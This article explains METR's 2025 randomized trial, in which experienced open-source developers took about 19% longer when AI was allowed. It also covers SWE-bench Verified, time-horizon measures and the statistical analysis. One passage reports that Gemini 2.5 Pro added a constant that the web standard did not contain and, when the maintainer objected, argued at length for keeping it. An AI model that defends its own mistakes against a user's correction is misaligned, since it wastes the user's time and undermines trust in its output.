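# Randomized trials of AI coding assistance and what they imply for benchmark gains

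## The measures used in coding trials and benchmarks

AI coding assistants are programs, built on large language models, that write, edit and explain code. Researchers measure how much they help mainly through benchmarks and randomized trials. In a benchmark, an AI model works alone through a fixed set of programming problems, and a program scores its answers. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people's programming work to be done with or without AI, then compare the two conditions.

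In 2025 these methods gave results that were hard to reconcile. *Research Update*, from the research nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), gives an estimated "time horizon" of about one hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This means, roughly, that the model had even odds of completing, by itself, a software task that takes a skilled person an hour. Leading models of early 2025 could also resolve 40 to 52% of the real software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, according to a METR study of code review (2026). Yet *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a METR trial, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they were allowed to use such models than when they were not.

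METR studies how AI systems might cause catastrophes. It wants to know when they will greatly speed up AI research, because the better models that result could speed it up further. Becker and colleagues told the developers they recruited that benchmarks don't measure this kind of speed-up in real work, which is why METR ran a trial.

### From an issue to a merged change

Both the trial and SWE-bench Verified draw on open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to improve. A repository stores a project's code and the history of every change. Work usually starts with an issue, which describes a bug, a requested feature or some other task.

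Becker and colleagues give an example from pandas, a Python package for data analysis. Someone reported that its correlation function returned values well above 1, the maximum possible correlation. A contributor wrote a fix that clips the result to the range from -1 to 1 and submitted it as a pull request (PR), a proposed change that must be reviewed before it enters the project. The reviewer is often a maintainer, a person with authority to accept or refuse changes. Reviewers read and test the code, checking its correctness, its performance and its fit with the project's style. In the pandas case, the reviewer asked whether other functions needed the same repair. Once the contributor has dealt with the comments, a maintainer merges the change into the project and the issue closes. Code is mergeable when a maintainer judges it good enough to accept as it stands.

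Code review practices vary widely between projects. Some projects have a single contributor, and some merge changes without review. The projects in METR's trial had very high standards, and the developers recorded their working time both before and after review. The total included time spent on fixes that a reviewer requested, but not time spent waiting for the reviewer.

### Random assignment and confidence intervals

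If developers chose when to use AI, comparing the tasks they did with it to the tasks they did without it would be nearly useless. They would use AI for the tasks that suit it, so a difference in time could come from the tasks as easily as from the AI.

In METR's trial, developers first listed the issues they planned to work on. A simulated coin flip then assigned each issue to an AI-allowed or AI-disallowed condition, so the developers did not choose which issues allowed AI. They could still decide not to use AI when it was allowed. The trial therefore estimates the effect of having AI available, which may differ from the effect of using it on every issue.

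METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Other trials assign people, so each participant works either with AI throughout or without it throughout. A trial has to assign people if every participant does the same task once. Programmers differ greatly in speed, but when a trial assigns tasks, each person works both with and without AI, so much of that difference cancels and a small group can yield a usable estimate. METR (2026), reviewing designs for future experiments, notes that assigning people gives less power to detect an effect.

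Trials that assign tasks and trials that assign people are also open to different selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. In a trial that assigns tasks, developers can choose not to submit the ones they dread doing by hand, so the trial loses the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Assigning people eases that problem, but developers who might have to do all of their work without AI have more reason to refuse to join.

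Even with random assignment, one group may get more of the harder issues by chance. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that would capture the true value about 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. For METR's estimated 19% slowdown, the interval runs from 2% to 39%. Zero lies just outside it, so the data fit poorly with no effect, but they fit a trivial slowdown about as well as one twice the size of the estimate. The interval accounts only for chance. If developers withhold certain tasks, the whole range can be too high or too low, and a larger sample would narrow it without correcting that error.

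### Completion time and speed

METR's trial reports the change in completion time, which Becker and colleagues define as

change in completion time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

A negative change in completion time means the work went faster with AI. Other writers use a speed factor, the time without AI divided by the time with it, where 1 means no effect and 2 means twice as fast. To convert a change in completion time to a speed factor, add 1 and take the reciprocal. For example, a change of +19% gives 1 ÷ 1.19, or about 0.84.

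| Change in completion time | Speed factor | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| +100% | 0.5 | 200 minutes |
| +19% | 0.84 | 119 minutes |
| 0% | 1 | 100 minutes |
| −18% | 1.22 | 82 minutes |
| −50% | 2 | 50 minutes |
| −56% | 2.27 | 44 minutes |

The gap between the percentage reduction in time and the percentage increase in speed widens as effects grow. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues as finding a 56% speedup on a set programming task. This means 56% less time, or about 2.3 times as fast, though a reader could easily take it as 1.56 times as fast. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use "speedup" loosely, since the word refers to a rate and they report a change in time.

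The sign of a reported effect can be misleading. For ten developers who took part in both the original trial and a later one, METR reports "a speedup of -18%", with an interval from -38% to +9%. METR means that tasks took 18% less time, although a negative speedup would literally be a slowdown. This is a speed factor of 1.22, with an interval from about 0.92 to 1.61. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the figure as new research showing an 18% productivity boost, noting that METR itself considers the data unreliable.

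An average speed factor also can't be converted directly into an average change in time. METR asked outside experts to forecast the speed factor before the trial, then converted their answers to changes in time. If a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to double or halve a developer's speed, the speed factors of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25, which looks like a gain. But the tasks would take 0.5 or 2 times as long, which also averages 1.25 and looks like a loss. Becker and colleagues note this problem. It doesn't explain the large gap between the trial's result and the experts' forecast that tasks would take nearly 40% less time, but it is a reason not to compare small differences between studies that average in different units.

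### How SWE-bench Verified produces a score

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Developers had already resolved each issue, so it comes with the human-written change that the project merged, called the golden patch, and the tests that accompanied that change.

The benchmark evaluates agents, which are AI models that can read files, edit code and run commands over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and edits the files. No person reads the edited code. Instead, an automated grader, a program that scores code by running tests on it, applies two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. Tests in the first group failed before the golden patch and passed after it, so an edit that passes them has fixed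 the reported problem, as far as the tests can detect. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the patch, and are included to catch edits that break something else. An issue counts as resolved only if the code passes both groups, and the score is the share of issues resolved.

"Verified" refers to the issues, not to the agent's answers. In the original SWE-bench, some tests rejected good solutions. For example, one issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning package, reported that the software ignored a setting. The tests required a warning with the exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not read. OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 issues, with three reviewing each one, and discarded the 68% in which at least one reviewer saw a serious fault.

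Most of the 500 issues that passed screening are small. The screeners estimated that 196 would take under 15 minutes to fix and only 45 would take more than an hour. Tasks in METR's trial took two hours on average, even for developers who knew the code very well.

A score also depends on the software around the model, which supplies its tools and instructions. OpenAI notes that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on an easier version of the benchmark, depending on that setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independently run results, reports that scores rose significantly after the setup was upgraded in February 2026. Epoch AI earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's issues contain errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

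### How a time horizon is defined

A benchmark percentage has no obvious meaning outside the benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale in units of human working time. It used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine-learning research. One task, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to infer the rules for converting data between two formats from examples and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster.

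METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. (Where timings were missing, researchers' estimates filled in.) Agents then attempted each task several times. For each agent the researchers fitted a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

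The fitted parameters are h and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was estimated at 56 minutes on the first set of tasks. METR (2026), in a revision with 228 tasks, gives 60 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 32 to 106 minutes.

Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon doesn't measure how long they run. A one-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can reliably do an hour's work. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 10 to 15 minutes. The 50% success rate reflects both the share of tasks an agent can do and chance on any one attempt. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier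 AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The most important detail for comparison with the trial is that the professionals whose times define this scale came to each task with little or no knowledge of its background, like new hires or freelance contractors. When METR timed people on a few issues from its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. A "one-hour task" on this scale may therefore be a much shorter job for someone who has worked on the project for years.

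Equal steps on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard, either. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. No formula converts a horizon directly into a speed factor. METR (2026) points out in a note on the measure's limitations that this would require knowing how long a person working with the AI spends writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand.

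### Five quantities to keep apart

Studies of AI coding assistance measure at least five different things, and "productivity" can refer to several of them.

- Time on a fixed task is the working time for a job that someone defined before random assignment. It is a fixed outcome, meaning that AI cannot change what the researchers count. METR's +19% belongs here.
- Believed time saved is what developers report when someone asks them how much AI helped. In METR's trial they estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.
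- Output is an amount of work in a given period, such as lines of code or pull requests. Becker and colleagues cite earlier studies with gains of 14 to 51%, and warn that AI can raise such counts by making code wordier or by leading people to split one change into several. Output can also rise while each task takes longer, if people put in more hours.
- Test-passing code satisfies an automated grader. SWE-bench Verified counts this, and METR's time-horizon tasks use automatic scoring too.
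- Mergeable code satisfies a maintainer. An agent's patch can pass every test and still lack documentation or break the project's style rules, and a developer who wants to merge it has to spend time putting that right.

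## The 2025 METR trial and its 19% slowdown

METR ran its trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 issues, about 490 hours of work, in open-source projects they knew well. The sample was small and the result surprised both the developers and the experts METR had consulted, so the result's reliability depends a good deal on how METR collected the times and calculated the 19% slowdown from them.

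### Recruiting developers and assigning issues

METR looked for people with long experience of a large, mature project through its own contacts, on Reddit, and among active contributors to popular projects on GitHub, which hosts open-source code. Of the 51 people who filled in a form, METR selected about 20 who had a substantial record on their project and were free to take part. A few dropped out early. Becker and colleagues also stopped collecting work from three people and excluded their issues from the results, two because their projects had suspended development and one because they had cheated extensively on the first issues.

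The 16 developers who remained had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each made about 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes). Their 14 projects included scikit-learn and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell programming language. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, but one JavaScript library with about 8 million lines raises that average considerably, and ten of the 14 had fewer than a million.

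Developers listed only real work that they wanted to contribute to their projects. METR asked them to split anything longer than two hours into smaller pieces where they could, and developers said afterwards that the issues were typical of their work but on the small side. The developer forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI before METR flipped a simulated coin to decide whether AI was allowed. Developers completed 136 AI-allowed issues and 110 AI-disallowed issues.

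On AI-disallowed issues, developers could not use generative AI, including for code autocompletion, but they could use search engines. On AI-allowed issues, they could use any tool they liked. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. METR paid for Cursor subscriptions and trained each developer during a 30-minute call. The training ended once the developer could get the agent to change a file in their own project, and could then accept and undo the change. Before the study, 93% of the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor.

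Developers then worked through their issues in whatever order they preferred, usually recording their screens, and reported their working time before and after review.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Becker and colleagues considered paying a bonus for each finished issue, but thought this might lead developers to split issues up or lower their standards. Hourly pay avoids those problems, but it also gives developers no financial reason to hurry, whether or not they are allowed to use AI.

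### From completion times to 19%

In METR's trial, AI-allowed issues took 34% longer on average than AI-disallowed issues. This simple comparison overstates the slowdown because random assignment happened to put slightly harder issues in the AI-allowed condition. Developers forecast that those issues would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the AI-disallowed issues. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

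Becker and colleagues therefore took their main estimate from a regression, an equation fitted to all 246 issues at once:

log T = a + b × AI + d × log F + error.

Here T is the time the issue took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. The variable AI equals 1 if AI was allowed on the issue and 0 if it was not. The fitted values of a, b and d minimise the sum of the squared errors.

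The regression includes the forecast because issues vary greatly in size, and this variation can easily hide the effect of AI. The forecasts predicted a good part of the variation, with a correlation of 0.59 between forecast and actual times on AI-disallowed issues. Including them lets the regression compare issues that looked equally hard in advance, which makes the estimate more precise and corrects for the uneven assignment of hard issues. This doesn't bias the estimate, because developers made their forecasts before the coin flip. If they had rated difficulty after finishing each issue, their ratings might have depended on whether they had used AI.

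The equation uses logarithms because they turn ratios into differences. An issue that takes twice as long as similar issues counts the same whether the extra time is 20 minutes or four hours, so a few very long issues can't dominate the result.

To get a percentage, take an AI-allowed issue and an AI-disallowed issue with the same forecast. The terms a and d × log F are the same for both and cancel out, so the logarithms of their times differ by b on average. Undoing the logarithm, the AI-allowed issue takes exp(b) times as long. METR's data give a value for b of about 0.172, and

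exp(0.172) − 1 ≈ 1.19 − 1 = 0.19, or 19%.

The same calculation gives the 95% confidence interval. The standard error of b, which measures how much b would vary by chance between trials like this one, is about 0.08. The interval for b extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.015 to 0.329. Applying exp(b) − 1 to both ends gives the published interval, from +2% to +39%.

Becker and colleagues attribute the gap between 34% and 19% to the AI-allowed issues being harder. This probably explains most of the gap, but not all of it. Forecast times were about 9% longer for the AI-allowed issues, and adjusting for that still leaves a slowdown of about 23% (1.34 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 1.23). The remaining few points come from averaging the logarithms of the times instead of the times themselves.

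### Errors in the times and missing issues

The main estimate relies on developers' own reports of how long they worked, and they knew which issues allowed AI. To check these reports, Becker and colleagues estimated the slowdown again from the total length of the screen recordings. They got 25%, against 24% from the self-reported times for the same issues, so misreported time can't explain much of the result. The recordings don't show whether developers worked at a different pace because they knew they were in an experiment.

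By the end of the study, 27 issues had not gone through review, so the time needed for any fixes was unknown. METR filled in the average for each condition, which was about 15 minutes for AI-allowed issues and 9 minutes for AI-disallowed ones. To test how much this could matter, Becker and colleagues assumed that unreviewed AI-allowed issues needed no fixes and unreviewed AI-disallowed issues each needed an hour. This assumption heavily favours AI, but the estimated slowdown was still 14%. With the conditions swapped, it was 23%.

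Unfinished issues are a more serious concern. Suppose developers gave up on hard issues more often when they couldn't use AI. The completed AI-disallowed issues would then be easier than the completed AI-allowed ones, and AI would appear to slow people down even if it had no effect. The forecasts would only partly correct for this, since some issues turn out to be harder than expected.

Developers had promised to finish everything on their lists, but they left 7 AI-disallowed and 6 AI-allowed issues undone. Among developers with no such unfinished issues, the slowdown was 21%. Developers also deliberately dropped another 24 issues, 11 of them because they proved too hard. They told METR that whether they could use AI did not affect these decisions, and METR's researchers reached the same conclusion after reviewing the dropped issues.

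That evidence is reassuring but rests on judgement. The completed issues split 136 to 110, in the direction that selective dropping would produce. But a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence of selective dropping.

METR also checked whether developers followed the rules. In 54 labelled recordings of AI-disallowed issues, it found three in which the developer used AI, at least once apparently by accident. In 44 recordings of AI-allowed issues, developers did not use AI about 16% of the time. Both departures make the two conditions more alike, which would normally shrink the measured effect, so they are unlikely to have caused the slowdown. Using AI may have slowed developers by somewhat more than 19%. However, METR labelled shorter recordings first, so these rates may not hold for longer issues.

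The slowdown remains under several changes to the analysis. METR assigned 25 early issues by a different random procedure, and excluding them gives a slowdown of 20%. Becker and colleagues got similar results when they left the forecast out of the regression, replaced it with the forecast of time with AI, or gave each developer a separate baseline. AI-allowed issues almost always took longer, whether one compares the quickest issues in each condition, the middle ones or the slowest, so a few very slow issues don't explain the result. METR also estimated the effect for each developer separately, and three-quarters were slower with AI allowed.

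The order in which developers worked on issues is a possible source of bias that remains untested. They chose the order after they knew which issues allowed AI. If they did the AI-disallowed issues when fresh and the AI-allowed ones when tired, fatigue would make the AI-allowed issues take longer. No developer reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues could not rule it out.

### How much 16 developers can show

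Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reran the regression on the data METR released for each issue and reproduced the result exactly, finding a slowdown of 18.8% with an interval from 1.6% to 39.0%. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who acknowledges substantial help from Anthropic's Claude with the analysis code and the writing. Its claims about METR's trial are fairly easy to check, however, because the data and code are public.

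Lijo's main statistical concern is the small number of developers. A simple confidence interval treats the 246 issues as independent evidence. But if AI helps some developers and hinders others, many issues from one person are mostly evidence about that person. One developer contributed 28 issues and another only two. Statisticians can allow for this by clustering, which treats each developer's issues as a group when calculating the uncertainty.

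Whether clustering is necessary depends on the question. Becker and colleagues point out that they assigned issues, not people, to the two conditions, and that they didn't draw their developers at random from a larger population. There is a good case for treating the issues separately when estimating how AI affected these 16 developers. Clustering is appropriate when estimating how AI would affect other developers like them, because differences between people then matter. Becker and colleagues tried several versions of clustering and got similar intervals, though repeatedly resampling developers, and then issues within each developer, gave a somewhat wider one.

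Common clustering methods tend to make intervals too narrow when there are as few as 16 groups. Lijo used the jackknife, which recalculates the slowdown with each developer left out in turn and uses the variation among the 16 results to measure the uncertainty. It then widens the interval further because there are so few developers. The interval runs from −0.2% to +41.6%, so it just includes zero.

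Lijo tested the jackknife on simulated trials in which 16 workers did 15 tasks each and AI affected some workers more than others. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 88% of the time when calculated without accounting for the grouping of tasks by worker, 91% with a common clustering method, and 95% with the jackknife. This is a good reason to prefer the jackknife here, although the simulations estimated total time rather than the logarithmic average in METR's regression.

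A lower limit of +1.6% differs little in practice from one of −0.2%, because either way the data are barely compatible with no effect. More importantly, both intervals exclude substantial time savings. The developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, which is almost five standard errors from METR's estimate. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against large savings in this setting than for a slowdown among experienced open-source developers in general.

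The 19% figure is also rough because the trial was too small to detect modest effects reliably. Lijo calculates that a trial with METR's design would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 25%. Detecting a 10% effect equally reliably would take about 1,350 issues and proportionally more developers. With a standard error of 0.08, an estimated slowdown must be at least about 17% for the confidence interval to exclude zero. If the true slowdown were only 5 or 10%, any trial of this size that found a statistically clear slowdown would therefore have exaggerated it. This doesn't show that METR's estimate is too high.

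### A typical issue and total hours

The 19% slowdown from METR's regression is a change in the geometric mean of completion times, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the times and exponentiating the result. It roughly measures how much longer a typical issue takes with AI, which may differ from the change in total hours.

For example, suppose two issues would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, one takes 50 minutes and the other takes 200. One time halves and the other doubles, so the geometric mean stays at 100 minutes, a change of 0%. But the total rises from 200 minutes to 250, an increase of 25%.

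Lijo estimated both quantities from METR's data, with and without an adjustment for the forecasts. The ranges in brackets are 95% jackknife intervals.

| Change with AI allowed | Adjusted for forecasts | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean (typical issue) | +18.8% (−0.2 to +41.6) | +23.0% (+0.8 to +50.0) |
| Ratio of average times (total hours) | +24.0% (+0.4 to +53.2) | +33.7% (+8.7 to +64.4) |

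Dividing the raw averages gives the 34% in the bottom right corner. Adjusting for the forecasts lowers it to 24%, and switching to the geometric mean lowers it to 19%, which is METR's headline figure and the lowest of the four.

The forecast-adjusted figures are the better ones to compare, since random chance made the AI-allowed issues harder. They differ from each other because times on AI-allowed issues were more spread out. Even after accounting for the forecasts, the logarithms of those times had a standard deviation of 0.66, against 0.60 for AI-disallowed issues. More spread raises the ordinary average relative to the geometric mean, as in the example with two issues. If the logarithms follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average is exp(s² ÷ 2) times the geometric mean. The ratio of average times should then be about

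1.188 × exp((0.66² − 0.60²) ÷ 2) ≈ 1.23,

which is close to the 24% that Lijo estimated directly.

The two summaries could also differ if AI affected long issues differently from short ones. Lijo gives a hypothetical case in which AI makes the typical task about 10% slower but cuts total hours by about 10%, because it saves so much time on the longest tasks. METR's data show little sign of this pattern, although the trial was too small to rule out a moderate one.

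METR defines the effect as a ratio of average times, which corresponds to total hours. Becker and colleagues note that their regression gives this ratio only under certain conditions, including that the errors follow the same distribution whether or not AI is allowed. They reported no sign of unequal spread in the first version of their paper. The difference between 0.66 and 0.60 is small enough to be chance, so the true effect on total hours could be 19%, 24% or something else in the wide range around them. Lijo recommends using the change in total hours because it answers the question a manager would ask, but also calls METR's choice defensible.

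### The share of issues on which AI helped

AI can slow developers down on average even if it speeds them up on most issues. Suppose four issues would take 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes without AI, and with AI they take 12, 22, 32 and 42 minutes, in some order. The average rises by two minutes. If each issue took two minutes longer, AI helped on none of them. But if the 20-, 30- and 40-minute issues took 12, 22 and 32 minutes, and the 10-minute issue took 42, AI helped on three of the four.

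METR's trial can't distinguish these cases, because developers did each issue only once, and nobody knows how long an AI-allowed issue would have taken without AI. Using a standard method called Makarov bounds, Lijo found that the observed times fit AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. Even this range ignores the chance variation from having only 246 issues.

The upper end of the range is possible only if AI saved some time on most issues and wasted a great deal on the rest. That pattern is extreme, and the true figure may be far lower. But the trial doesn't support the claim that AI slowed developers down on most issues, and a developer who remembers it helping more often than not could be right.

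### What METR says the trial does not show

Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI fails to speed up most software developers, since the people and projects in the trial were unusual. They expect that the developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects both contributed to the slowdown, and they say their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in code that a developer doesn't know. They also draw no conclusions about work other than software development.

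The trial doesn't show that the slowdown would persist with better models. Developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Becker and colleagues thought that faster and more reliable systems might speed up the same developers on the same projects, possibly soon.

The trial also doesn't rule out better ways of using the models that existed then. Cursor normally had a model generate only a few thousand tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) per request. A system that made many attempts at the same problem and picked the best, or a model trained further on the project's own code, might have been more useful.

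A later version of the paper also cautions that developers with much more experience of AI tools might save time, and that the average slowdown doesn't mean AI slowed every participant. Some of the 16 appear to have worked faster with AI, although the estimates for individuals are very imprecise because each rests on at most 28 issues.

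## Why the developers in the trial took longer

Random assignment shows that allowing AI lengthened completion times by about 19%, but it doesn't show why. Becker and colleagues therefore used surveys, interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of issues to examine 20 features of the trial that might have contributed. They concluded that five probably contributed and six probably didn't, and that the evidence on the other nine was unclear. A revision of the paper later the same month added a tenth unclear factor, the possibility that the developers who agreed to take part were unusual.

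| METR's judgement | Factors |
|---|---|
| Probably contributed (5) | Over-optimism about AI; familiarity with the code; large and complex repositories; unreliable AI output; knowledge of the project that nobody had written down |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unrepresentative issues; wider scope with AI; order of work; who agreed to take part; speed traded for ease; poor first versions of pull requests; unskilled use of AI; waiting for AI; tools that did not get the best out of the models |
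| Probably did not contribute (6) | Unfamiliar code editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished issues; the way of measuring time; the choice of statistical method; outdated models |

Most of the factors in the last row concern measurement or missing data, and METR still found a slowdown when it checked those factors. Some developers had to switch from their usual editor to Cursor, but those who used comparable editors in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI allowed. Developers mostly used current models, although GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, appeared in 11% of the AI-allowed recordings that METR labelled.

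### Comparisons between small groups of issues

Becker and colleagues warn readers not to lean on any single piece of this evidence, because the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups. To make such comparisons, they add a variable X to the main regression. X might equal 1 if the developer had used Cursor before the trial and 0 otherwise:

log T = a + b₁ × AI + b₂ × X + b₃ × (AI × X) + d × log F + error.

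The change in completion time is exp(b₁) − 1 for issues where X is 0 and exp(b₁ + b₃) − 1 where X is 1. The coefficient b₃ therefore measures how much the effect of AI differs between the two groups.

The standard error of b₃ is roughly 0.16, twice that of the overall effect, which was about 0.08. Estimating an effect from half of the issues multiplies the standard error by √2, and taking the difference between two such estimates multiplies it by √2 again. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero only if b₃ is at least 1.96 × 0.16, or about 0.31. Since exp(0.31) is about 1.37, a difference that large would be, for example, no effect in one half of the issues and a 37% slowdown in the other.

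A real difference could easily be smaller than that, so finding a similar slowdown in two groups doesn't show that the factor is irrelevant. Chance can also produce false leads, since on average one in 20 comparisons will look statistically significant even when no real difference exists.

For some factors, METR has only developers' own accounts and no comparison of this kind. Becker and colleagues note that they often asked developers targeted questions about ideas the research team already had, which could have influenced the answers.

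### Developers who already knew the answer

Familiarity with the code is the best supported of the five factors that METR thinks contributed to the slowdown. During the second half of the study, developers rated their experience with each type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert). They also rated how much documentation or searching they would need. They gave both ratings, like their time forecasts, before the coin flip.

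The slowdown was larger on issues where developers had more experience of the task and on issues where they could work mostly from memory. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. It comes from only about half of the issues, so by the calculation above, a gap between two equal groups would have to reach about 56% to be distinguishable from chance.

Developers' comments about their work fit the same pattern. One was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares a change) for the first time and thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another asked Cursor how the project tested a certain kind of change, and it found a helper function the developer hadn't known about. But a developer who looks after a specialised part of a project said there was "no way agent mode can do better than me" there.

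AI would plausibly save these developers little time because they already knew their projects. Much of the work in an unfamiliar project is finding out where things are and how they fit together, and METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues. An assistant that removes most of that searching could help a newcomer far more than a maintainer.

Familiarity alone explains why the AI saved developers little time, but not why they took longer. They were free to ignore the AI, so if it had only been useless, they could have worked at their normal speed. They must have kept spending more time on it than it saved them, possibly because they overestimated how much it was helping.

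### Large projects and unwritten knowledge

Developers told METR that AI worked less well in large and complicated code. One said the AI had made odd changes elsewhere in the project, which took time to find and remove, and that on a big restructuring it "introduced as many errors as it fixed". Another said the AI began editing random parts of a file, and blamed the file's size.

METR doesn't show that the slowdown was greater in the larger repositories. It bases its argument on these remarks and on a comparison with earlier trials, which found time savings on small, new programs. Those trials also differed in participants, tasks and model age, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of project size.

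People who work on old projects also accumulate knowledge that they never write down. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know the right place to make an edit. Another explained that a strange-looking line had to stay because it kept the software compatible with older data. The model lacked the maintainers' knowledge of what data the code would have to handle, and explaining it all in a prompt was hard.

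Domenic Denicola, one of the 16 developers, described this kind of problem in detail. He is the sole active maintainer of jsdom, a project of about a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. When he asked Cursor's agent to write large numbers of tests, it ignored conventions that it could have learned from examples in neighbouring folders. For instance, it left out links to the issues that the tests covered, and it invented new test cases when it should have reproduced the bug a user had reported. He had to keep checking its output and adjusting his prompt. Eventually it would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong again, and he would have to restart the session.

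Some of the failures Denicola met had nothing to do with unwritten knowledge, so better project documentation would not have prevented them. Much of jsdom implements public web standards, which are long, precise documents. Denicola expected language models to be good at turning these into code, but they tended to write from an outdated or mistaken memory of the standard. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro added a numbered constant that the standard didn't contain, and when he objected, it produced long arguments for keeping it.

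### Rejected and repaired code

The 13 developers with Cursor usage data accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. When they rejected one, they sometimes tried another prompt and sometimes gave up and wrote the code themselves. One developer spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve an issue, then undid everything and started again by hand.

A tool that fails more than half the time can still save time overall if each failure wastes little. For example, each attempt might take five minutes to prompt, wait for and check, and 44% of attempts might succeed. Each success must then replace more than 5 ÷ 0.44, or about 11, minutes of manual work for the developer to save time overall. A maintainer who could make the change by hand in ten minutes would lose time on average by using the tool.

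However, the 44% figure probably makes the AI look worse than this example implies. In *Not So Fast*, which draws on private comments from METR, Newman (2025) points out that Cursor's acceptance figures include autocompletions as well as the agent's edits. A developer can ignore a bad autocompletion in a moment, but may spend several minutes reading and testing an agent's work before rejecting it.

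The code developers accepted also needed work. Every developer reported having to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three-quarters said they read every line of it. Their projects had strict standards, and some of the changes were stylistic ones that nobody would have made to a throwaway program, such as simplifying code or making it follow the project's conventions.

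Developers may not spend less time checking code as AI writes more of it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but bugs per developer, incidents per pull request and time spent on code review had all grown several times faster than those gains. These data don't come from a randomized trial, so other changes at the companies could explain part of the growth.

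### Where the time went

METR paid people to watch 128 screen recordings, about 143 hours, and label the developer's activity at a resolution of roughly ten seconds. It discarded recordings that were badly broken, showed cheating, or differed from the developer's reported time by more than 20%. That left 74 recordings, 44 of them showing work on issues where AI was allowed.

With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for or reading information. They spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI to respond (about 4% of their time), and reviewing and cleaning up its output (about 9%). They were also idle, with nothing happening on the screen, for a somewhat larger share of the time.

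These shares can't be compared directly across the two conditions, because the AI-allowed issues took longer. Newman adjusts for this and finds that testing and debugging took developers about as many minutes with AI allowed as without it, and so did managing files and tools. The savings in coding and searching were smaller than they appear in the chart.

Are the shares large enough to account for the slowdown? Take an issue that needs 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Reviewing and cleaning up then takes about 10.7 minutes (9% of 119) and waiting takes about 4.8, which makes 15.5 minutes. That falls short of the 19 extra minutes, and it also has to make up for whatever AI saved on coding and searching. If AI saved 10 minutes there, prompting and additional idling must have taken 13.5 minutes:

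15.5 + 13.5 − 10 = 19.

Waiting for the AI and reviewing its output don't take enough time by themselves to outweigh a moderate time saving, but they would with a modest amount of prompting and idling added. Developers can therefore take longer overall even if no single activity is very slow.

The 10 minutes is only an example, and the recordings can't give a full breakdown of the 19%. METR had the shorter recordings labelled first, and developers often didn't record small changes they made after review. Newman reports that many of the issues with the largest slowdowns are missing from the labelled set. If most of the time lost on those issues went to one activity, such as long, failed attempts to get the AI to do the job, the chart would understate it.

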